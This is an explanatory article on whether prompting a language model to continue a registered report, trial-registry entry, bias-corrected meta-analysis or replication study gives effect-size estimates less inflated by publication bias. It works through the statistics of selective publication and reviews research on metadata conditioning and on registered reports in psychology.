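# Prompting a text predictor to write registered reports, trial-registry results, meta-analyses and replication studies: does it give less biased estimates?

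## Text predictors, selective publication and the proposed remedy

A language model asked how well psychotherapy works for major depression gives the number that documents on the subject would give, which may not be the true one. Of 55 psychotherapy trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, 13 were never published, according to *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, a review of the depression literature. The published trials give a standardized effect size of 0.52, and adding the unpublished ones lowers it by a quarter, to 0.39, according to *Raising Awareness for the Replication Crisis in Clinical Psychology*. A model learns from journal articles and from the reviews, textbooks and news stories that repeat them, so most of its training text on this question is based on the published trials.

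One proposed remedy changes the prompt rather than the model. Selective publication removes fewer disappointing results from some kinds of document than from others. The user writes the opening of a document of a less affected kind, lets the model continue it, and takes the estimate from the continuation.

### Prediction, conditioning and the assistant

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a document and has to predict what comes next, over a very large collection of books, articles, web pages and code. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, calls a model that has gone through only this stage a base model. The essay points out that a model needs some grasp of long multiplication to correctly continue a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?" A base model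 is the standard example of a text predictor, a model that continues text as its training documents would.

A text predictor's output depends on its context, and this dependence is called conditioning. The term comes from probability theory, where the chance of rain differs from the chance of rain given a black sky. Similarly, the number most likely to follow "the effect size was" across all documents may differ from the number most likely to follow it in a document that opens as a drug company's press release. A prompt supplies this context, which determines the kind of document the continuation should resemble but doesn't change the model itself.

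Most people use an assistant, which developers make from a text predictor in the second stage of training, called post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes this stage as teaching the model to play one particular character, helpful and honest, through methods that include training on curated conversations and reinforcement learning from human ratings. Marks and colleagues argue that the result is still in large part a predictor, whose continuations now centre on that character, though they are unsure how complete this account is. This matters for the remedy because a text predictor given the first lines of a journal article continues it, whereas an assistant may either do the same or answer as an adviser would, with a rounded figure and a word of caution.

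### How selective publication inflates an estimate

Selective publication, usually called publication bias, is the tendency of results to be published more often when they are positive or statistically significant. *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment*, the study that the psychotherapy figures come from, defines it as a tendency of authors to submit, or journals to accept, papers according to the direction or strength of their findings.

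An effect size states how large an effect is. The commonest one, Cohen's d, is the difference between the means of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points more than usual care does, and patients typically vary by 10 points, d is 0.20. By convention this counts as a small effect. (The psychotherapy figures above use Hedges' g, a close relative of d.)

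Suppose the drug's true effect is 0.20 and many teams test it, each with 50 patients on the drug and 50 on usual care. The teams assign patients to groups at random, so their estimates scatter around 0.20. The standard error, which measures this scatter, is about √(2/50), or 0.20, as large as the true effect.

Each team then runs a significance test and calculates a p-value, which is the probability that a study of this size would give an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the drug did nothing. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, which happens when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In the example, that threshold is 1.96 × 0.20 = 0.392, so a team that finds exactly the true effect, 0.20, has a non-significant result.

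Now let journals print only the significant positive results. The cut-off of 0.392 lies 0.192 above the truth, which is 0.96 standard errors. On a normal (bell-shaped) curve, about 16.8% of cases lie further out than that, so roughly one study in six appears. The mean of those that do is

$$0.20 + 0.20 \times \frac{\varphi(0.96)}{1-\Phi(0.96)} = 0.20 + 0.20 \times \frac{0.252}{0.168} \approx 0.50,$$

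where φ(0.96) is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off and 1 − Φ(0.96) is the share of the curve beyond it. The published record puts the effect at two and a half times its real size, and it does so although no team has made an error or hidden a patient.

The same calculation for a drug with no effect gives a published mean of 0.47, so it is hard to distinguish a small effect from none by averaging the published studies. One in six studies is published when the effect is small and one in forty when there is none, but journal readers can't see how many studies were run.

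Larger studies reduce the problem. With 193 patients per group, half of all studies reach significance and the published mean falls to about 0.28. With 394 per group, four in five reach significance and the mean is about 0.22. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, simulated how power affects the overstatement. For a true d of 0.5, significant results overstated the difference by a factor of 1.13 at 80% power and 2.86 at 10% power. Trials usually aim for at least 80% power but often fall short because planners tend to assume a larger effect than the real one, as *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing* explains.

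The example assumes that no other results are published, which is an extreme case. *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* reports that, among 238 completed trials funded by the Stanley Medical Research Institute, a psychiatric research funder, 86% of the positive trials were published and 53% of the negative ones. With those two rates, the published mean in the example is about 0.23, which is close to the true effect. But non-publication is only the first source of bias. Authors can also switch to whichever outcome came out well, or describe a failed trial favorably. In a set of 142 psychotherapy papers, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* counts 49 with negative results and only 12 whose abstracts conclude that the therapy did no better than the control. Positive trials also received nearly twice as many citations as negative ones. Citation bias may affect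 a language model more than a careful human reviewer, because every citation adds another sentence to the training text, while a reviewer counts each trial once.

Together these filters leave a literature that makes the world look more positive than it is, as *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues in the context of automated research systems. A perfect text predictor that learned about the drug in the example only from this literature would answer 0.50. A bigger or better-trained model would not help, because 0.50 is the right prediction of what the documents contain. Improving the estimate requires text that went through a weaker filter and a way of making the model draw on it.

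### Careful conditioning

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, discussed in detail how to get good work from a predictor by choosing its context carefully. They wanted useful output, above all research on how to keep advanced AI under control, without leading a powerful model to predict what a dangerous AI would write.

Hubinger and colleagues compare a predictor to a system that forecasts what a set of cameras will show. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole procedure that turns the world into training text: what people write down, what reaches the internet, and what developers collect and keep. Prompting the model amounts to supposing that the camera has recorded a certain stretch of text, so a user can condition on observations but never directly on facts. In an example they borrow from earlier work, a user can ask for the case in which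 the camera shows a diamond in the vault, but not for the case in which the diamond is there. Selective publication can be seen as a flaw in this camera. A prompt can't condition on a drug's real effect, and the closest it can come is to condition on a document whose writers had little chance to filter the results. Hubinger and colleagues also note that a predictor offers no way to get at something that never came before the camera, so no prompt can recover the results of a trial that nobody wrote up anywhere.

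They do show that a label on a document can change what a model writes. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it replied that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit), it wrote the introduction to a report, which announced a full solution and promised to outline it later. They concluded only that they had elicited a document that claims to solve the problem, and they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt. The example is even weaker as evidence about text predictors, because that version of GPT-3.5 had already been through post-training and the label did not seem to work on the base model. The same risk applies to effect sizes, since a continuation can have the headings and sober tone of a registered report and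 still contain the inflated number.

The paper says little about which kind of document to prompt for. It suggests training models on text tagged with its date and web address, so that a user could condition on a page from a reliable source rather than a page that only claims to come from one. It adds that a tag is still only an observation, which somebody could have faked or mislabelled. Its list of open problems includes the question "If we condition on metadata tags from reliable sources, can we increase model accuracy?" The paper does not discuss publication bias or claim that one scientific genre gives more accurate numbers than another, and registered reports, trial registries, meta-analyses and replications play no part in its argument.

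Later work on such tags has mostly studied training efficiency and general performance, which leaves the question about accuracy open. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of pretraining and omitting it for the rest, so that the finished model doesn't need it. In the experiments of *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens (word fragments) to match one trained without them on 100 billion, while labels for quality, topic or format brought no noticeable speed-up. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that tags can hurt on some tasks, because the model becomes worse at working out from a short context what sort of text it is reading. Ordinary models learn from text without tags,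 so a prompt that says "Registered Report, Stage 2" gives them only words that could also appear in a student's exercise or a blog post.

Hubinger and colleagues were also unsure whether conditioning still describes a model after post-training. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is the optimistic view that reinforcement learning from human feedback only selects one conditional of the pretrained model, which they consider plausible but uncertain. Hubinger has since become more confident about pretraining, writing in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that training on prediction alone has continued to produce predictors even as models have grown much larger.

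### Five kinds of document and the filters they target

The remedy applies careful conditioning to selective publication, which Hubinger and colleagues did not do. It assumes that the numbers in certain genres are closer to the truth, and that the model has learned the difference well enough for a genre label, the part of the prompt that names the kind of document, to bring it out. Five genres are the obvious candidates, though they do not all correct for the same filter.

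A registered report is an article that a journal reviews and accepts in principle before anyone knows the results. It is meant to keep the results from influencing whether researchers submit a study or journals accept it. Preregistration, in which researchers post their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, makes it harder to change the analysis afterwards but does not guarantee publication, so a study with disappointing results can still go unpublished.

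A trial registry is a public database, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers enter a trial before or as it starts and can later post its results. It is meant to keep trials from going unreported. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, attributes most non-publication to investigators and sponsors who never submit their null results, and less to journals that reject them. Registries are aimed at this larger cause, since researchers can post results there without publishing a journal article. Each entry also names the planned outcomes, so readers can see if researchers later change them.

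A bias-corrected meta-analysis pools many studies and adds a statistical model of which results are missing or inflated. Like a trial registry, it addresses selective publication, but it does so after the fact and by estimation. *Raising Awareness for the Replication Crisis in Clinical Psychology* reports that one such correction lowered the effect of cognitive-behavioural therapy for adult depression from 0.67 to 0.42. The reliability of such a figure depends on the model of the missing studies, which nobody can check directly.

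A replication study repeats an earlier study to see whether the result recurs. The original may have been published because chance pushed its estimate past the significance threshold. The replication collects new data, so if it is published whatever it finds, its estimate is not inflated in this way. *Manipulating the Alpha Level Cannot Cure Significance Testing* reports that in the best-known replication project, by the Open Science Collaboration, the average effect fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications.

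Critical commentary includes letters, comments and reanalyses that dispute a published finding. It targets favourable interpretation, in which researchers present a weak result confidently in the abstract. It is also selective, since people seldom write to a journal to say that a finding looks sound.

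## What a genre label does to the prediction

Critical comments cover an unusually doubtful set of findings, so a model continuing one would predict lower numbers even if commentators reported every figure just as journals do. Prompting with a genre label can reduce bias only if the label changes how documents report an effect. If it also changes which effects the documents are about, it can distort the estimate.

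### The formula

Let q be the question, for instance how much a certain drug lowers blood pressure, and let g be the genre. Write θ for the true effect and r for the result that a document reports. A perfect text predictor gives each possible result the probability

$$p(r \mid q, g) = \sum_{\theta} p(r \mid \theta, q, g)\; p(\theta \mid q, g).$$

The factor p(r | θ, q, g) is how often a document of genre g reports the result r when the true effect is θ. The factor p(θ | q, g) is how common that true effect is among the questions like q that the genre covers. The predictor multiplies the two for each possible true effect and adds up the products. It therefore averages over true effects rather than conditioning on one, which formalizes Hubinger and colleagues' point that a prompt can condition on observations but never directly on facts.

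For the average prediction, let m_g(θ) be the mean result that the genre reports when the truth is θ, and π_g(θ) the share of its questions with that true effect. Let π(θ) be the share among all questions like q, whatever the genre. The user wants the mean of θ under π. The prediction misses it by

$$\underbrace{\sum_{\theta} \left[m_g(\theta) - \theta\right]\pi_g(\theta)}_{\text{reporting bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\theta} \theta\left[\pi_g(\theta) - \pi(\theta)\right]}_{\text{composition effect}}.$$

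This error is zero if two conditions both hold. The first is fair reporting, m_g(θ) = θ for every θ, which means that results in the genre may vary but equal the true effect on average. The second is an uninformative label, π_g = π, which means that once the question is fixed, the genre gives no further information about the size of the effect.

The condition on the label is harder to meet for some questions than for others. If the prompt names a drug whose effect is already settled in the training text, the genre label changes the prediction little. For a new or vaguely described claim, the label can matter a great deal. Even an unbiased prediction is an average over claims the predictor can't distinguish, so it can be wrong about each of them.

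Andrews and Kasy (2017) had already modelled the filter behind the reporting bias in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*. They treat a study's probability of publication as a function of its result, estimate this function from systematic replications or from collections of studies on one question, and use it to correct the published figures. Such a filter affects both terms of the error. It raises the average published result, and it removes more studies of small effects than of large ones, so the journals' mix of claims shifts even if editors never choose topics based on whether the claims are true.

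### Journals and replication reports: an example

Suppose half of all claims in a field are true, with d = 0.40, and half are false, with d = 0. The average true effect is 0.20, which is the best estimate for a claim when nothing else is known about it. Every study has a standard error of 0.20, as in the previous section's drug example, and journals print only significant positive results, meaning estimates above 0.392.

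A study of a true claim clears this bar 51.6% of the time, and the studies that clear it average 0.55. For a false claim, the figures are 2.5% and 0.47, the same as for the drug with no effect. True claims therefore account for 0.516 / (0.516 + 0.025), or about 95%, of the printed results, and the average of all printed results is 0.55.

Replicators in this field report their results honestly and publish all of them, whatever the outcome. But they choose claims they find suspicious, and 80% of the claims they test are false. The average effect in their reports is therefore 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08.

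| Documents | Average for true claims | Average for false claims | Share of true claims | Prediction | Reporting bias | Composition effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims, fairly reported | 0.40 | 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Journals | 0.55 | 0.47 | 95% | 0.55 | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| Replication reports | 0.40 | 0 | 20% | 0.08 | 0 | −0.12 |

About half of the error in the estimate from journals arises because false claims are rarely published. The replication reports contain no misleading numbers, but the estimate from them is less than half the correct size.

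The 80% figure is invented, and real replication projects have tried to avoid that kind of choice. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022) describes their selection rules. The Open Science Collaboration's project in psychology took the last experiment in each article, which made the choice effectively random with respect to significance. A project in experimental economics replicated the most important significant result of every eligible study.

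These rules don't favor some published claims over others, but published claims are already a selected group. In the example, replicating published findings at random would give an average of 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. That is correct for a user asking about a published finding, but nearly double the correct average for one asking about an untested idea. So whether a label is informative depends on which claims the user has in mind.

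### When the label only half works

So far the predictor has been certain of the genre. In practice it has to infer the genre from the prompt. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a training corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. The model's prediction is an average over the two sources, weighted by how probable the context makes each, so a few Reddit-like sentences can tip it towards Reddit. The same holds for genres:

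$$p(r \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{g} p(r \mid q, g)\; p(g \mid \text{prompt}).$$

If the label "replication report" leads the model to put only half its weight on replication reports, it predicts about 0.32, halfway between 0.55 and 0.08. This looks like a sensible moderate effect, but it averages a figure that is much too high with one that is too low. With about three-quarters of the weight on replication reports, the prediction would match the true effect of 0.20, and a user who checked it would wrongly conclude that the prompt had removed publication bias.

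Because replication reports are rare, a text predictor can realistically assign only about a 50% probability that a document labelled "replication report" is one. Suppose one in a hundred documents on such claims is a replication report, and the words "replication report" occur in 90% of these and in 1% of the others, such as articles that discuss someone else's replication. The probability that a document containing those words is a replication report is then 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or 48%.

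Now the user adds a heading that, independently of the prompt's other cues, is ten times as common in replication reports as elsewhere. The probability that the text is a replication report rises to 90%, and the prediction falls to about 0.13. The imitation is better, but the prediction is further below 0.20, and a perfect imitation would give 0.08. Tuning a prompt until its answers look right on a few known cases can therefore settle on a mix of genres that will give wrong answers on other cases.

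### Numbers, questions and wording

A genre label can change the reported numbers, the choice of questions, or only the wording. These effects show up differently in the output, and a user can look for the differences by sampling many continuations about one named claim and varying the sample size stated in the prompt.

If the genre label changes the reported numbers, the predictor writes some non-significant results, which it doesn't do without the label. The average estimate falls from 0.55 to 0.40 for a true claim and from 0.47 to 0 for a false one. The drop is smaller when the stated sample is larger, because selection for significance inflates large studies less.

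A change in which questions are studied affects the average estimate however large the studies are. In the example, if every study were very large, the journals would average about 0.39 and the replication reports would still average 0.08. More of the continuations would report no effect, but those that found one would report it at full size. The change is easier to see if the prompt leaves the claim open, because the model then fills in different claims, probably the famous disputed ones.

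When only the wording changes, the continuation has a preregistration statement, cautious adjectives and a limitations section, but the effect size is still 0.55. The problem is harder to spot when the number changes because the text sounds rigorous. Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested something close to this in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. They showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a quantity such as customer retention, and asked for a single figure.

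When one source disagreed with the rest, adding a plausible description of its method moved the models most of the way towards its figure. Adding statistics moved them further, and impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from 2,400 cases, had about 74% of the extra effect of valid ones. The models usually recognised such an interval as impossible when they reviewed the claim alone. Telling them to check the statistics made some models more sceptical, but of valid figures too. The experiment shows that methodological language can shift an estimate whether or not the method is sound, but because the competing numbers were in the prompt, it doesn't show what happens to a number that a model recalls from training.

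Evidence on whether a prompted attitude changes estimates is mixed. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports that a prompt pushing for a negative conclusion strongly reduced the effect that four leading models estimated from the same simulated data on mergers. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reanalysed published studies. Its average effect size came within 0.05 of the original in 24% of studies under a neutral prompt and 28% when the prompt told it to act as a sceptical reviewer. That is no clear difference, though this measure would miss a modest shift in one direction. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) found that models updated their stated probabilities only about 5% to 25% less when evidence was presented as somebody's report.

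### Do models learn what each source reports?

Research on labels in training suggests that a label can lead a model to use some of what it learned from one kind of document. None of the studies below measured effect sizes or other numerical estimates of magnitude.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained small models on 3.3 billion tokens, placing a marker for "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line according to an automatic score. When they started the model from the "good" marker, the average toxicity of its text was 0.0011, against 0.0141 for a model trained normally. The model had still learned from the toxic text, but it had learned to associate that text with the "bad" marker. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses a similar marker for unsafe passages.

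Developers could similarly mark every result that its authors would have published whatever it showed. Someone would have to identify those results, whereas Korbak and colleagues had a classifier for toxicity.

Most models were not trained with such markers, and a label in the prompt seems to affect them less. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* compares a model trained on documents preceded by their web addresses with an ordinary model. Putting a suitable address, often an invented one, before test questions raised average accuracy by 0.5 percentage points in the model trained with addresses and by 0.1 in the ordinary model. The choice of address mattered more when the prompt contained no worked examples. On one set of common-sense questions, the model trained with addresses scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of the message board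 4chan. A Wikipedia address made the text of both models less toxic, so the name of a source does affect an ordinary model, at least in its tone.

In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect with plain instructions. Asking for an answer based on Wikipedia increased the share of text that matched Wikipedia word for word by 5% to 105%, depending on the model and task, while asking for other sources lowered it. This is evidence that naming a source can lead a model to reproduce its wording. Getting a model to reproduce a registered report's number is harder, since it may have seen that number once and the journal figure many times.

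Labels for document format are the closest to a genre label. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, average accuracy on test questions rose from 46.7% to 47.5% when a model trained with topic and format labels received fitting ones. The paper also describes a way to amplify a label by exaggerating the difference between the model's predictions with and without it, but warns that the result is no longer a faithful probability distribution. Amplifying a genre label this way would shift an effect-size estimate further than the genre's documents support.

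The closest test of whether a model answers the same question differently depending on the source is about geography. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on news articles and asked them 1,700 multiple-choice questions whose correct answers differ between countries, such as which agency releases census numbers. A model succeeded on a pair of prompts if changing the country shifted its preference to the right answer for each country. A 3-billion-parameter model succeeded on 21.4% of the pairs when trained without location tags and 24.1% when trained with them. At 1 billion parameters, the figures were 6.0% and 7.8%.

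The tags helped a little and model size helped more, but even the better model didn't switch in about three-quarters of the cases. These are small models by current standards. Still, national facts of this kind are probably easier to separate than the reporting habits of scientific genres, because newspapers in each country repeat them constantly.

Prompt length also matters. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found that address tags in training improved test scores only when the prompt included several worked examples. In the artificial languages of *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tag-trained models failed completely with five tokens of context but had almost no trouble with 50 or 100. They predicted the next token better than ordinary models only when they were given the tag. An opening of several paragraphs is therefore likely to work better than a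 title for a user without tags.

Developers have begun to use such tags in larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model, describes starting each training document with a line that gives its content type (code, book, paper or web), language, domain and source. A category as broad as "paper" would not separate a registered report from an ordinary article. Castillo and colleagues go further and feed descriptions of the upcoming text through a separate channel, which the text cannot alter. This removes the uncertainty about the source that produced the 0.32 above. Their 3-billion-parameter model followed these descriptions more strongly than comparable open models followed prompts, and it resisted attempts to override them. With a genre description in that channel, the prediction would reflect that genre alone, including its composition effect.

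Two studies tested whether models learn which sources to believe. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a model on statements about famous people under disguised names, each starting with one of two random strings. Statements with one string always agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and statements with the other never did. When later trained on new statements, the model learned more from those with the reliable string. The difference was small, and in one test the model learned more from statements with a string it had never seen than from those with the reliable one. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with two named news sources: the trained model repeated the answers of the more reliable one.

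For effect sizes, this kind of learning could lead a model to treat the more biased source as more reliable. In both experiments, a source counted as reliable when it agreed with the rest of the training text, and other texts are more likely to repeat a journal's inflated effect than the smaller figure in a trial registry.

Repetition also matters when the sources are in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts about invented people and organisations. Most models chose the version from a government body or newspaper over one from an individual, but repeating the less credible version could reverse the choice.

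## Registered reports in psychology

Of the five genres, registered reports give the most reason to expect fair reporting, because journals accept them before the results exist. Comparisons with ordinary articles support this, but also suggest that registered reports test a different mix of hypotheses.

### Review in two stages

The journal *Cortex* launched registered reports in 2013, and more than 300 journals have adopted the format, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists. Researchers first submit a Stage 1 manuscript with their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers can still improve the study, because nobody has run it yet. If the plan satisfies the editor, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the finished paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The researchers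 then run the study and submit a Stage 2 manuscript, which adds the results and discussion to the approved introduction and methods. Reviewers check that the researchers kept to the plan and that the data justify the conclusions, but they can't reject the paper because of its results.

The promise to publish stops editors from rejecting negative findings and gives researchers a reason to write them up. The fixed plan makes it hard to try several analyses and report whichever reached significance (p-hacking), or to present an unexpected finding as if it had been predicted (HARKing, or hypothesizing after the results are known). Changes to the plan must be minor and need the editor's approval.

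This protection doesn't cover everything in the finished article. In a doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O’Mahony (2023) examined 170 registered reports and found that 9% also contained an unregistered study. Three-quarters contained exploratory analyses, which researchers can add after seeing the data. The reports usually label these clearly, but their results are no better protected than those in an ordinary article. Editors also still choose which proposals to accept, and so influence which questions registered reports cover.

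### 44% against 96%

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 registered reports that psychology journals had published by November 2018 with 152 ordinary articles, sampled at random from a search of 633 journals for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis". For each paper, they recorded whether the authors reported support for the first hypothesis, counting partial support as positive. Authors reported support in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

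Direct replications, which repeat an earlier study's method as closely as possible, made up 58% of the registered reports and less than 3% of the ordinary articles, according to O’Mahony. The preprint of *An excess of positive results* reports that, without direct replications, 50% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles had positive results. These percentages imply that 15 of the 30 original studies (50%) and about 16 of the 41 replications (39%) among the registered reports were positive. Replications therefore account for only about 6 of the 52 percentage points between the two kinds of article.

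Coding the first hypothesis in each article may have widened the gap. Researchers writing an ordinary article can put a hypothesis that worked first, whereas those writing a registered report settle the order before they have results. The coders also knew which kind of article they were reading.

### What the rates imply

The share of positive results depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true and on how well the studies detect them. If π is the share of true hypotheses and α is the error rate, the chance that a test of a false hypothesis comes out positive, then

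$$\text{share positive} = \pi \times \text{power} + (1-\pi) \times \alpha.$$

Suppose the registered reports had 90% power, a demanding standard, and a 5% false positive rate. If π is the share of hypotheses that were true, the 44% of results that were positive give 0.44 = 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π), so π is 0.39 / 0.85, or about 46%. With 80% power π would be 52%, and with 50% power it would be 87%, because weaker studies miss more of the true effects.

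For the ordinary articles, the same calculation gives π = 0.91 / 0.85, or 107%, which is impossible. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 90% power would support only 90% of them. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, make the same argument about sports science, where earlier work had found support for more than 80% of hypotheses. At the usual 80% power, at least a fifth of studies should fail to support their hypotheses, even if researchers test only correct ones.

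Counting partial support weakens this argument a little. If each hypothesis had two independent tests with 80% power, and success on either counted as support, 96% of studies of true hypotheses would be positive. That would match the rate in ordinary articles only if psychologists never tested a false hypothesis.

The gap also gives a rough idea of how strong the filter would have to be. Suppose that authors of ordinary articles test the same mix of hypotheses with the same power, so that 44% of their tests are positive. For 96% of the published results to be positive, a negative result must have about one-thirtieth of a positive result's chance of appearing in print:

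$$\frac{0.44}{0.44 + 0.56\,w} = 0.96 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \approx 0.033.$$

The true filter is probably weaker than this, since researchers p-hack some negative results into positive ones instead of leaving them unpublished. The estimate's most doubtful assumption is that the two groups test equally plausible hypotheses.

### Other reasons for the gap

O'Mahony's thesis dealt with some of these problems. Journals that offer registered reports may have stricter standards, so O'Mahony matched each of the 170 registered reports with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period. Only three journals in the sample of Scheel and colleagues had supplied both kinds of article. O'Mahony also coded every hypothesis in each article, so the results don't depend on whether the first hypothesis was a favorable one.

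After articles with no identifiable hypothesis were excluded, 140 registered reports and 241 ordinary articles remained. On average, a registered report fully or partly supported 46% of its hypotheses and an ordinary article 78%. The figure for registered reports is almost the same as in the earlier study, but the figure for ordinary articles is 18 points lower. The gap is still large in this better-matched comparison, but the rate for ordinary articles is arithmetically possible. At 90% power, it would require 86% of hypotheses to be true, which is hard to believe.

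The thesis lists several explanations other than reduced bias. Replications were again more common in the registered reports, with 28% containing a direct replication of somebody else's study, compared with 3% of the ordinary articles. Researchers may also choose the format for ideas they expect to fail, because in-principle acceptance protects them from the consequences of a negative result. Neither study measured how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand, so neither can rule this out. Both explanations are composition effects, in which the two formats differ in the mix of hypotheses they test.

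A third possibility is that the format attracts careful researchers who would have reported their results honestly anyway. This is a serious objection for an editor deciding whether to adopt the format, because the format itself might have no effect. It matters much less to someone prompting a text predictor, who needs a genre with unbiased results, whatever the reason.

Some negative results may also come from experiments in which the treatment didn't change what it was meant to change. Many psychologists include a manipulation check, such as asking participants whether a sad film made them sad. Among articles with such checks, O'Mahony found that registered reports passed 77% of them on average and ordinary articles 95%. Selective reporting probably explains part of this gap, since researchers can easily drop an experiment whose check failed. But the lower pass rate also means that some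 registered reports tested a treatment that had little effect on the participants' state, so their estimates of that state's effects will be too low.

In parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities, the hypotheses are probably all false. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran an early version of registered reports from 1976 to 1992, and *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) compared them with the journal's other articles. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) summarizes the results: 8.4% of findings were significant in the registered reports and 28.4% in the other articles.

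If psychic abilities don't exist, riskier hypotheses can't explain this gap, because every hypothesis in both groups was false. Fair reporting of sound experiments would then give positive results at most about 5% of the time, and the registered reports came close to that rate. But the two groups may have differed in experimental quality. Sensory leakage, where participants pick up the answer by ordinary means, produces false positives that no publication format prevents.

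The parapsychology result is the best evidence here that the format is associated with fairer reporting and doesn't merely attract weaker hypotheses, but it comes from one unusual journal. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of studies on the format in psychology, describes the evidence as limited and lists better reporting of null results among the potential benefits.

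### Ordinary preregistration

Ordinary preregistration doesn't guarantee publication, and usually nobody reviews the plan. In *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found a large difference in effect size between preregistered studies and others. They drew 900 effects at random from psychology articles published between 1912 and 2018, none of which mentioned preregistration, and collected all 93 usable preregistered studies they could find.

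Where possible, they converted each article's main effect to a correlation, r, and ignored its sign, so 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The median r was 0.36 without preregistration and 0.16 with it. For two groups of equal size, d = 2r / √(1 − r²), so these medians correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.77 and 0.32.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preregistration. Of the 93 preregistered studies, 51 were replications and only 16 described themselves as registered reports. Preregistered studies were also more likely than the others to use a between-subjects design, where each participant experiences one condition, rather than a within-subject design, where each experiences all of them. The median effect was 0.34 without preregistration and 0.12 with it in between-subjects studies, and 0.38 and 0.31 in within-subject studies. Because effects were smaller in between-subjects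 studies, some of the overall difference comes from the mix of designs.

Wiseman and Watt note that only one earlier study in psychology had examined ordinary preregistration by itself. It paired 193 studies that had earned a prize or badge for preregistration, excluding registered reports, with related non-preregistered articles from the same year. About 68% of results were positive in both groups. The mean effect, again as a correlation, was 0.29 with preregistration and 0.36 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The data were compatible with either a modest reduction or none.

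The authors' counting method may have hidden a gap in positive rates between preregistered studies and ordinary articles. They counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis in the preregistered studies, but nearly every test in the results sections of the ordinary articles. Minor tests give positive results less often than main ones, so this probably lowered the positive rate of the ordinary articles.

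The two studies report similar median correlations for ordinary articles (0.36 and 0.30) but different ones for preregistered studies (0.16 and 0.28). Much of the disagreement therefore comes from which preregistered studies each one included. A likely reason is that Schäfer and Schwarz's sample contains many replications, which in psychology often find much smaller effects than the original studies did.

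Researchers also depart from their plans. Bennett and colleagues examined 2,006 sports science articles from 2024, of which 201 were preregistered. Results fully supported the hypothesis in 45% of the preregistered studies and 57% of the others. Of the 134 preregistered articles that stated a hypothesis, 93 (69%) had registered a different one or none. Although these studies were preregistered, their plans did not prevent researchers from choosing a hypothesis that fitted the results.

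Preregistration seems to work better when someone checks the plans. Wiseman and Watt studied a registry at the University of Edinburgh's Koestler Parapsychology Unit, whose administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study and don't let researchers withdraw it once testing has begun. Studies in the registry supported 16% of their hypotheses, compared with 47% for unregistered studies in the same journals. But of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies, eight had not yet returned results and researchers had discontinued another five, so even a supervised registry can end up without some results.

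The largest comparison comes from political science. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to code 101,475 articles published since 2010. In a validation sample, the model detected article features more reliably than trained graduate students did. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported at least one significant result in the abstract, and 1.7% reported only null results.

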